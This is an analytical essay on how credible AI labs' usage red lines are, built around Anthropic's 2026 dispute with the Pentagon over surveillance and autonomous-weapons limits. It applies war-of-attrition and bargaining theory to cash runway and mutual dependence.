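# Financial runway and the credibility of AI labs' red lines

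## Red lines, runway and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, attach conditions to the use of their products. Many of these conditions are negotiable for an important enough customer, but labs also name a few uses that they say they will refuse to everybody. A lab can make this promise for free, but keeping it may mean losing a contract, a whole class of customers or, if it refuses a government, a good part of its business. Why should anyone believe that a lab will still refuse when refusing becomes expensive?

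In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to drop two red lines or face exclusion from government work. Anthropic kept both, and the resulting dispute is still before the courts.

### Four terms

A red line is a use or action that a lab says it will refuse no matter what anyone offers or threatens. For example, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

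A red line is credible when the other side believes, with good reason, that the lab would be willing and able to refuse even if refusing lost it money. A lab with $10 billion in yearly sales is easy to believe when it says it will turn down a $10 million contract. But a lab that sincerely wants to refuse may run out of money, and a rich lab may not care enough to refuse.

Runway is how long a lab can operate at its current rate of loss before it needs new money. A lab with $12 billion in the bank that loses $1 billion a month has twelve months of runway, and a lab that earns more than it spends has unlimited runway.

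Exposed revenue is the part of a lab's revenue that the party pressuring it can cut off, directly or through others. If the Pentagon can tell an aircraft maker to stop buying a lab's coding tools, the aircraft maker's payments are exposed revenue, even though they don't come from the Pentagon.

Exposed revenue can shorten runway a good deal. Write *C* for a lab's cash, *L* for its monthly loss and *E* for its monthly exposed revenue. If the pressing party cuts off all of *E* and the lab's costs stay the same, runway falls from *C*/*L* to *C*/(*L* + *E*). The lab with $12 billion and a monthly loss of $1 billion would, with $500 million a month exposed, have eight months instead of twelve. Profit doesn't give complete protection either. A lab with the same cash and the same exposure that makes $200 million a month would start losing $300 million a month, and its unlimited runway would become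 forty months. (The figures are invented, and a real lab could cut its spending. It could also find that the dispute had frightened off the investors it was counting on.)

### The contract and the two refused uses

The statement of undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic announced a deal with the General Services Administration, the federal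 government's purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military customers contained both of the restrictions that later caused the dispute. They prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human decision. The terms were already looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

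Both bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic could therefore refuse to sign a contract term or supply the next model, but it could not stop a customer from misusing a model the customer already had.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. After that, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a standing policy, and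 other suppliers could have asked for the same.

Anthropic had a different reason for each line. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough, an objection that a better model could in principle remove. It objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as a violation of fundamental rights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also argued in emails to the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators did not have in mind when they wrote the existing law. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law does not rule out those kinds of surveillance, so "all lawful uses" could not have settled the matter for Anthropic even if the Pentagon meant it honestly.

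The Pentagon denied wanting either use. In February its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had never affected a government mission. If both accounts are accurate, the dispute was over who gets to decide, not over any planned operation. Hegseth described it that way when he told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon.

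It is also not entirely clear how absolute the lines were. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call the company in real time and ask for an exception. Michael took this as a claim to a role in approving operations, while the US District Court for the Northern District of California took it as an offer to relax the usage policy. On either reading, a refusal with an exception procedure is weaker than one that holds whatever anyone offers, and a negotiator who hears about the procedure has some reason to think the line can move.

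### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defense requires, and compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

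These threats rest on opposite premises, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Money is also more useful against the first. A lab with a long runway can survive losing even many customers, but it cannot wait out a valid legal order to supply, however much cash it has. Money would help there only by paying for lawyers to contest the order.

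Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had already offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

President Donald Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. He went further than he had threatened to on 24 February, writing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, even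 business unrelated to the military. Anthropic still had to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

Hegseth's order to contractors put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than the loss of the contract did. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In its reply that evening, the company told the Pentagon that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position and that it would go to court. It told customers that Hegseth had no power to do what he had announced, and that a designation could apply only to their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Customers who believed this had less reason to leave, so the legal argument was a way to protect revenue as well as to prepare the lawsuit.

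Federal agencies still moved quickly to stop using Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration suspended them on the platform it runs for other agencies, the Treasury announced it was ending all use, and the departments of State and of Health and Human Services gave similar instructions. OpenAI, a rival lab, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

Hegseth signed the formal supply chain risk designation on 3 March, and the letter reached Anthropic the next day. The designation is a legal finding that lets the US military exclude a supplier from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. Congress created the power to guard against sabotage by adversaries, and Anthropic said the government had never before publicly used it against an American company. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military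 operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot access a model after delivering it.

Hegseth relied on two statutes: 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) documents the second with the text of a court order.

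The talks continued after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, a day after it, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." No agreement followed. The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In April, while the removal was still under way, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy it.

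### Two lawsuits

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company facing exclusion under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors.

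On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked all three measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still serve other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

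Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. A week later, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the blacklist still stood. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one, a decision that Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described as a victory for Trump and Hegseth. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

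The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it up. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. No later report of a decision by the full court has surfaced.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own purchases and from the work contractors do for it. It cannot make those contractors stop doing business with Anthropic altogether, which was the part of Hegseth's announcement that put the most revenue at risk. The dispute is a standoff, in which both sides are harmed until one gives way or a third party ends it. More than nine months after the ultimatum, neither side has publicly conceded the disputed term.

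It is unclear how much credibility could have helped Anthropic in this dispute. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, while the D.C. Circuit majority rejected the claim of retaliation. If Lin is right, even a perfectly believable refusal might have changed little. A government has no reason to keep threatening a lab that clearly won't change its mind, unless it wants to frighten the lab's competitors.

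### Five views of when a refusal is believable

Anthropic has held to its refusal so far. Five competing explanations fit that fact, and each implies something different about what the next lab should expect.

1. The side with the larger reserves can outlast the other, so a lab's refusal is as believable as its runway is long.
2. The outcome depends on who needs whom, and a lab that its customer cannot easily replace can refuse even with little cash.
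3. The other side believes a refusal when giving in would cost the lab more than holding out, for instance because its staff or its other customers would leave.
4. Raising more money makes a lab easier to press, because the money brings investors and spending commitments that give a government more to threaten.
5. No company can outlast a state, or should: Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI which reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the military unsure of its own tools.

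## The view that the side with larger reserves can outlast the other

A dispute that costs both sides money every day seems to favor the side with more money. On this view, a government that wants to know whether a lab will keep a red line should estimate the lab's runway from its cash and losses, then compare that with how long the government can hold out. The lab's sincerity hardly matters, because even a lab that cares deeply about its red line has to give in when it can no longer pay for staff and computers. A government that can predict when that will happen only has to wait.

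The economic model behind this view is the war of attrition, in which each side pays for every day it holds out and the last to quit wins the prize. The basic version leaves out reserves and makes a strange prediction about who wins.

### The basic model

Maynard Smith introduced the model in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) to explain how animals settle contests in which they display but do not injure each other. The animal that continues longer wins something worth *v*, such as a territory. Both animals lose *c* for each unit of time the contest lasts. If the loser quits at time *t*, the winner ends up with *v* − *ct* and the loser with −*ct*.

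In a dispute over a red line, the lab's *v* is how much it values keeping the line over conceding, and the government's *v* is how much it would gain from the term it wants. The lab's *c* is mostly lost revenue, while the government's *c* might be the trouble of working with a worse model.

No fixed plan for when to quit is stable. If every contestant plans to quit at the same moment, one who waits slightly longer beats them all. Planning to hold out for a very long time doesn't help either. Once the planned cost exceeds half the prize, a contestant with an even chance of winning loses on average, and would do better to quit at the start. What remains is to quit at random, and two lines give the rate:

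- Holding out for a short time *dt* costs *c·dt*. If the rival quits at rate *h*, it also wins the prize with probability *h·dt*, which is worth *v·h·dt*.
- A side will leave its quitting time to chance only if the cost and the gain are equal, so *h* = *c*/*v*.

Suppose that a lab and a government each lose $100 million a month during a dispute and each value winning at $1 billion. Each then quits at a rate of 10% a month. The dispute lasts five months on average, so together they lose an average of $1 billion, which equals the value of winning. Each side wins half the time, so on average neither gains by fighting. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), a set of lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, proves that no other pattern of quitting is stable when the two sides are alike.

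Maynard Smith also considered whether a contestant should reveal how long it means to hold out. If announcements settled contests, every contestant would claim it would hold out forever, and rivals would soon ignore such claims. Telling the truth doesn't help either, because a rival who learns that the other side will quit soon will wait. A red line is an announcement of this kind, so in this model a lab gains nothing by declaring one. To be believed, a lab has to point to something the other side can check, such as its financial reserves, which are easier to verify than its convictions.

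When the sides differ, the result is strange, because each side's quitting rate depends on the other side's cost and prize. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) works out the general case. The government has to quit at the rate that keeps the lab undecided about quitting, which is the lab's cost, *c*, divided by the lab's prize, *v*.

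If the lab in the example cares twice as much about its red line, so that winning is worth $2 billion to it, the government's quitting rate falls to 5% a month, while the lab's stays at 10%. The lab then wins only a third of the time. Halving the lab's losses instead would have the same effect. A side's own strength therefore makes its rival hold out longer.

Few economists treat the random equilibrium as a prediction. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls it "quirky" and notes that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989) found it troubling. They suggested that the weaker side should concede immediately. The basic model allows that outcome, but it equally allows the stronger side to concede immediately, because either side does best to give up at once if it is sure the other will never quit. Something outside the basic model has to determine which outcome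 to expect.

### How a known limit decides the contest

Larger reserves can decide a standoff between a lab and a government. Suppose the lab will run out of money after 12 months, the government can last 18, and both know this. Suppose also that the government would accept up to three months of costs to win.

From month 9 onward the government will not quit, because the lab has to stop by month 12 and the prize is worth the remaining wait. The lab knows this, so it would quit at month 9 rather than pay for three more months with no chance of winning. That makes month 9 the lab's real limit, and the same argument then applies to months 6 to 9. Repeating the argument twice more moves the limit to the first day, so the lab concedes at once and neither side spends anything.

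The argument holds even if the limits differ only slightly. If the lab could last 18 months and a day, the government would concede at once instead. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson reach a similar conclusion for contests with an end date. In most economic applications, a drawn-out fight is possible only if quitting stops being better than waiting for the end at exactly the same moment for both sides. They expect such a coincidence only between identical sides.

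Economists had applied the same idea to price wars before Maynard Smith wrote about animals. A large firm sells below cost to drive out a small one, both lose money, and the firm with the "long purse" survives. Lester Telser argued in 1966 that the price war might never happen, because a small firm that expects an attack can line up enough money to survive it, and a large firm that knows this has no reason to attack. A lab could likewise protect its red line with cash that it never has to spend.

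Benoit first modeled an entrant with limited money facing an established monopolist, and found that the entrant stays out of the market. In a second model, presented in *Financially Constrained Entry in a Game with Incomplete Information* (Benoit, 1984), the monopolist suspects that the entrant may be committed to fighting until its money runs out. The entrant then sometimes enters, price wars can follow, and either firm may give up first.

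If each side knew how long the other could hold out, there would be no disputes. A lab with small reserves would drop its red line at the first threat, and a government would not threaten a lab with large reserves. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in dispute for more than nine months, so either they were unsure how long the other could hold out or something else mattered more.

Maynard Smith's paper also suggests a way for reserves to matter even if nobody runs out. Animals often settle a contest by a visible difference between them, such as who arrived first. In an experiment by Kummer, a male baboon left a female to the male who had been with her first, and when Kummer reversed the roles, the other male gave way. Maynard Smith showed that such a rule can be stable even if the difference has no bearing on who would win a long fight. If governments and labs both expect the richer side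 to win, the poorer side will give way, and the expectation will look correct. But a rule that the richer side gives way would be just as stable in his model, so a record of rich labs holding firm wouldn't by itself prove that their money was the reason.

### A runway calculation

A hypothetical lab has $30 billion in cash and normally loses $5 billion a year. It faces a government with 34.5 months left in office, roughly what the Trump administration had left when Hegseth designated Anthropic in early March 2026.

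If the dispute costs the lab another $5 billion a year, it loses $10 billion a year and its cash lasts 36 months, about six weeks longer than the government can hold out. The backward reasoning implies that the government should concede at once, so the lab holds its red line. If the dispute costs $6 billion a year, the lab loses $11 billion a year and its cash lasts a little under 33 months. The lab now runs out first, so it concedes at once.

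The outcome flips when the dispute costs the lab about $5.4 billion a year. In general, the lab can outlast the government if the yearly cost of the dispute is below *C*/*T* − *L*, where *C* is the lab's cash, *L* is its normal yearly loss and *T* is the government's remaining time in years. More cash raises this threshold, so if the dispute costs $6 billion a year, an extra $2 billion turns the lab's immediate defeat into immediate victory.

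Such a small difference is unlikely to decide real disputes. The lab doesn't know how many customers will leave, and it could easily misjudge the cost by more than the $1 billion that separates the two cases. It can also cut spending or look for new investors. The government's date is uncertain too, because a new administration may keep the old one's policy. Even with accurate figures, the backward reasoning works only if the lab is sure that the government would hold on through the last few months, the government is sure that the lab is sure, and so on for every step back to the first day.

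A little uncertainty makes the switch much more gradual. Suppose the government knows only that the lab has between $24 billion and $36 billion available, and considers every amount in that range equally likely. To last 34.5 months, the lab needs $28.75 billion if the dispute costs $5 billion a year and about $31.6 billion if it costs $6 billion a year.

| Yearly cost of the dispute | Runway with exactly $30 billion | Who concedes if both sides know this | Chance the lab can last 34.5 months if it has $24–36 billion |
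|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 40 months | Government | 84% |
| $5 billion | 36 months | Government | 60% |
| $6 billion | 33 months | Lab | 36% |
| $7 billion | 30 months | Lab | 13% |

Another $1 billion of yearly cost now lowers the lab's chance of lasting from 60% to 36%, whereas before it turned certain victory into certain defeat. The last column shows the chance that the lab has enough money, not the chance that it wins. A government that puts the lab's chance of having enough money at 36% might still choose to avoid the contest. In this version, reserves matter gradually, so every additional billion helps a lab even if it never has enough to be safe.

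### What happens when neither side knows the other's strength

The table treats the government's estimate as fixed, but each side learns about its opponent as the dispute goes on. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) modeled two firms that each want the other to leave the market and know their own costs but not their rival's. Firms with high costs leave early, so the longer a rival stays, the more likely it is to have low costs, and each firm grows more pessimistic.

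In this version, unlike the basic model, the side with lower costs tends to last longer, and long disputes occur because neither side knows at the start which side that is. A lab that is still refusing after nine months is therefore more believable than it was on the first day, since a weaker lab would probably have conceded by then. The government's persistence is likewise evidence that it can hold out.

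Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found that private information alone generally leaves a range of equilibria in which similar contestants behave very differently. Fudenberg and Tirole get a single equilibrium by allowing some chance that a firm's costs are so low that it should stay in the market forever, whatever its rival does. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) also selects a single equilibrium by including a small chance that the opponent never concedes. The reputation models behind the third view develop this idea much further.

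Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. In *Estimating a War of Attrition*, Takahashi (2011) adapted Fudenberg and Tirole's model to American movie theaters between 1949 and 1955, when they were losing their audience to television. In his estimates, theaters that were losing money stayed open if they expected to outlast their local competitors. A later version of the paper (Takahashi, 2013) used the model to measure how much competition and uncertainty about rivals delayed closures. However, the theaters were competing with other theaters, not with a government that could change the rules.

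*Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) points out that many applied models assume for simplicity that the two sides look alike, but a lab and a government don't. Myatt studied contests where one side looks stronger beforehand but nobody can observe actual strength. When he added a very small chance that a side has to fight forever, the side that looks weaker nearly always quit at the start, even when it valued the prize more. Two other small changes to the model gave the same result.

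If Myatt is right, a lab should worry about how strong it looks, and a large, well-publicized reserve could be worth more than the same money kept quiet. However, his result holds only if the chance of an opponent who fights forever is tiny. If the chance is larger, the weaker-looking side quits quickly but not instantly, and two sides that look about equally strong fight. A dispute as long as the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon fits his model only if the Pentagon did not look much stronger than Anthropic, or if each side saw a real chance that the other would never give in.

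### When the larger side quits first

A lab's size may not be a good measure of its staying power. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's *Exit* (1985) describes a case in which the larger of two firms leaves the market first. The firms have the same cost per unit, demand for their product is shrinking, and each has to run at full capacity or shut down.

The reasoning again works backward from the end. The large firm produces so much that, even as the only seller left, it would eventually push the price below its costs. The small firm, producing less, could stay profitable on its own for longer. Both firms know this, so the small one waits and the large one leaves. A large firm can avoid this outcome if its size gives it low enough costs, but in Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples the cost advantage it needs can be surprisingly big. Their later paper, *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (1990),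 models firms that can shrink gradually. The larger firm then cuts capacity first and keeps cutting until it is no bigger than its rival.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Exit from Declining Industries* used data on 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small and that small plants closed more often. But among plants of the same size, those belonging to large firms with several plants were more likely to close. *Small is Successful!?* tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, and participants behaved broadly as it predicts. When the experimenters added a bankruptcy limit, however, the theory no longer gave a single prediction. This is a problem for the reserves view, which relies on such a limit to determine who wins.

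Firms in Ghemawat and Nalebuff's model leave because staying no longer pays, not because they run out of cash. But size can also mislead when cash is the limit. A lab with $60 billion that loses $20 billion a year has three years of runway, while a lab with $10 billion that loses $2 billion a year has five. The bigger lab may also sell to more companies that a government can influence, and so have more exposed revenue. (A lab that can shrink quickly is safer than its current losses suggest, though it may fall behind its competitors while it economizes.)

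### Whether Anthropic could afford the fight

Some commentators on the Pentagon's ultimatum pointed to Anthropic's size. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* argued that the company, with a projected $18 billion in 2026 revenue, "could easily afford to walk away from a $200 million contract." The contract ran for two years, so its annual value was about half a percent of that revenue. O'Brien (2026), in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*, likewise wrote that Anthropic could afford to lose a defense contract. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that Anthropic had billions and could therefore pay for the best lawyers in the lawsuits.

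None of the three treated this as decisive. Understanding AI wrote that the Pentagon's leverage came from the supply chain risk designation, which could make other companies choose between Anthropic and the government. O'Brien warned that the designation could derail partnerships with other businesses. The Fortune commentary argued that Anthropic might not remain viable in the United States for much longer if every company that does business with the federal government had to certify that it used no Anthropic products. Those companies include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the government.

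Others put the danger first. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* called the designation "potentially fatal" to the business, because so many large companies do at least some work for the military. Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) expected a lasting blacklisting to cost tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) even counted the money Anthropic had raised, more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, as something the dispute endangered. The reserves view would count that money as protection. (The fourth view takes up this disagreement.)

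Most of these judgments are compatible, because they concern different costs. Losing the contract and going to court were both cheap. The disagreement was over the designation, and it depended less on how much cash Anthropic had than on how far the government's legal authority extended. Nuño Sempere, cited in a footnote in Astral Codex Ten, suggested that the designation might cover only a company's work on specific Pentagon contracts, which would be bad for Anthropic but not catastrophic. So far the courts have left Anthropic in roughly that position. The commentators who thought Anthropic could afford the fight now look closer to the truth, but only because the restrictions turned out to be narrower than Hegseth had announced.

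### When the lab is profitable

Profit changes the calculation more than a large bank balance does. A small profit only lengthens the runway, but a profit larger than the cost of the dispute makes it unlimited. If the invented lab normally earns $7 billion a year and the dispute costs it $6 billion a year, it still makes $1 billion a year, and its opponent can no longer hope that it will run out of money.

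A lab in this position can hold out indefinitely, but it may not want to, because conceding would bring it another $6 billion a year. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a firm that never leaves does better by staying, whatever its rival does. That is true of a profitable lab only if it also values its red line at more than the dispute costs.

Suppose the lab expects the government to hold out for all of its remaining 34.5 months and then give up. Ignoring interest, holding on is worthwhile if the lab values the red line at more than *cT*, which is about $14.4 billion if the dispute costs $5 billion a year and about $17.3 billion if it costs $6 billion. This threshold doesn't depend on the lab's reserves. A rich lab that values the line at $10 billion should concede, while a lab whose profit barely covers the dispute should hold on if it values the line at $20 billion.

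The government now has to estimate how much a lab's leaders value a red line, which no balance sheet records. Biologists can in principle measure everything an animal wins or loses by its effect on reproduction, but people have no such common scale for comparing money with injury, or money with a principle. Maynard Smith thought this was a major difficulty in applying game theory to people. An official who knows a lab's exact profits may have very little idea what its leaders would pay to keep Claude, or any other model, out of autonomous weapons. The leaders may not know either until they see how much they stand to lose.

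The backward reasoning also has a weakness when the lab is profitable. If the lab has no last day and the government does, the government should concede at once to every profitable lab that cares even slightly about its red line. Governments don't behave this way, partly because the end of a term doesn't force a government to give up the dispute in the way that running out of money forces a lab to.

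### What limits a government

A government is very unlikely to run out of money in a dispute with one supplier. Its limits come from elections, courts and what it needs the supplier for.

An election replaces the officials who started the dispute but doesn't necessarily end it, since their successors may want the same contract term or not care enough to reverse the policy. The 34.5 months in the example are therefore a guess at how long the government's determination will last. It could also fade much earlier if officials move on or the dispute becomes unpopular. A lab planning to wait for an election needs enough runway to keep going if the new officials agree with the policy.

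Courts work on a timetable neither side controls, and it can be much shorter than a presidential term. Anthropic had rulings in both of its cases within about six and a half months of suing, the second on 25 September, according to a Reuters report in Federal Times. The hypothetical lab, losing $11 billion a year, would have spent about $6 billion of its $30 billion in that time. If it had compared its runway only with the government's term, it would have conceded on the first day, even though it had more than enough money to reach a ruling.

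An approaching ruling gives both sides a reason to wait. One of Myatt's variants has a time limit, after which chance decides who gets the prize. A side will hold out until the limit if half the prize's value exceeds the cost of waiting that long. A lab that values its red line at $14 billion and thinks it has an even chance in court would spend up to $7 billion to reach a ruling, enough for 14 months of a dispute that costs it $6 billion a year. The government can make the same calculation, so a court date may prolong a standoff that one side would otherwise have abandoned.

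A court can also make a dispute cheaper without ending it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Judge Lin's final order as permanently blocking the measures she ruled on while leaving the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. If a similar order cut the invented lab's yearly cost from $6 billion to $1 billion, its runway would grow from 33 months to 60. Without the order, the lab would have to raise another $25 billion to reach 60 months. Good lawyers may therefore be worth more to a lab than a large funding round, but they are a less certain investment, since courts can disagree. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on the second statute.

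The Pentagon's operational needs were a more immediate limit. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that in February, before the ultimatum, an official admitted that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because other companies' models were behind in specialized government uses. Understanding AI expected that rebuilding internal systems around another model would be a headache, and added that some contractors might give up the Pentagon as a customer to keep Claude. These costs are the government's *c*. They give it a reason to settle, but they don't force it to stop on a particular date as a shortage of cash would.

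Insiders told Axios in March that rival models could need months to come close to Claude in warfare, which suggests that losing Claude would hurt the Pentagon most at first and less as competitors improved. If a rival caught up during the six-month phase-out, the Pentagon would never have to go without a model as good as Claude, and holding out would do it very little harm.

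## The view that the outcome depends on who needs whom

A lab with little cash may still be able to refuse a large customer if the customer has nothing as good to switch to. On this view, a government that wants to know whether a lab will keep a red line should look at its own operations before the lab's accounts. The government will probably accept the lab's terms if its analysts would struggle without the lab's model, but it has little reason to if another model would do nearly as well.

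The economic model behind this view is bargaining between two sides that both gain from a deal but disagree about its terms. Unlike in the war of attrition, they can settle anywhere between their positions and often have no reason to fight first.

### How bargainers divide a gain

Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how two people who take turns making offers would divide a sum of money. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) presents a short proof. Suppose money agreed in the next round is worth only a fraction *δ* of the same money agreed now. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side at least what it could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later. If the side making the offer gets a share *x*, the other side gets 1 − *x*, which has to equal *δx*, so *x* = 1/(1 + *δ*).

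The side that makes the first offer gets about 53% if δ is 0.9 and 50.3% if δ is 0.99. The split gets closer to half each as the time between offers shrinks. The two sides agree in the first round because both can work out what waiting would bring.

Most bargainers also earn something while they disagree. This is a side's inside option. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a woman selling her house. If she enjoys living in it while she haggles, she is in less of a hurry to sell and gets a better price. Each side then receives what it would earn during the dispute, plus half of whatever the deal adds:

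*x* = *d* + ½(*S* − *D*)

Here *S* is what the deal is worth to both sides together, *d* is what one side earns during the dispute, and *D* is what both sides together earn during the dispute. John Nash derived this kind of split in 1950 without modeling offers. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved that alternating offers give nearly the same split when delays between offers are short, as long as *d* is chosen correctly. If the sides settle because delay is costly, *d* is that side's income during the dispute. If they settle because the talks might collapse, *d* is what that side would have left after a collapse.

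Suppose a deal between a lab and a government is worth 100. During a dispute, the lab earns 40 by serving other customers, and the government gets 10 from an older model. The deal adds 50, which they split equally, so the lab gets 40 + 25 = 65 and the government gets 35. If the government then finds a substitute worth 40, the deal adds only 20, and each side gets 50. The lab gets 15 less even though its own finances haven't changed.

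The government can do equally well by making the dispute worse for the lab. If it scares off the lab's other customers and cuts the lab's figure from 40 to 10, the split is again 50 to 50, even if the government has no substitute. The Pentagon tried both methods against Anthropic by looking for other suppliers and designating the company a supply chain risk.

Cash reserves matter in this model because they make a side more patient. Muthoo compares them to a union's strike fund, or to the year's worth of coal that Margaret Thatcher had Britain's Coal Board store before it faced the miners' union. If a shortage of money makes the lab discount the future three times as heavily as the government does, the lab still gains from a deal, but it gets a quarter of the 50 that the deal adds instead of half, and ends up with 52.5 instead of 65. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that the result is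 more extreme if each side loses a fixed amount per round instead of discounting the future. The side with the smaller loss then takes everything or nearly everything, much as the side with slightly larger reserves won outright in the war of attrition.

### When a threat to leave matters

A side's outside option is what it would get if it left the relationship for good. Improving that option often makes no difference to the side's terms. In Muthoo's example, a seller would get £60,000 from a buyer. If somebody else offers her £59,000, the buyer can ignore it, because she would lose money by accepting. But if the other offer is £65,000, the buyer has to match it.

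The government in the example gets 35 from a deal worth 100. Having a permanent replacement for the lab's model would not improve its terms if the replacement were worth only 30 to it. If the replacement were worth 45, the lab would have to give the government 45, and how well either side could live with the dispute would no longer affect the terms. If the government could get 60 elsewhere and the lab 50, they would do better to part, because the deal is worth too little to match both alternatives.

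How much a rival's model helps a government in negotiations therefore depends on when the government can use it. Suppose the rival's model is worth 30. If the government can run it while still negotiating, the model raises the government's inside option and increases its share from 35 to 45. If the government must first end the relationship and rebuild its systems, its share stays at 35. A customer that can easily run several models side by side gets better terms even if it never drops a supplier.

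On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic a final offer with a deadline. In the usual bargaining model, a side can leave only after refusing an offer from the other side, which therefore always has a last chance to offer more. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant by Avner Shaked in which a side can walk away as soon as the other refuses its offer. In some equilibria of that variant, the other side believes that the offer is final, and in others it ignores the threat. Bargaining theory therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have believed Hegseth, who did carry out his threat.

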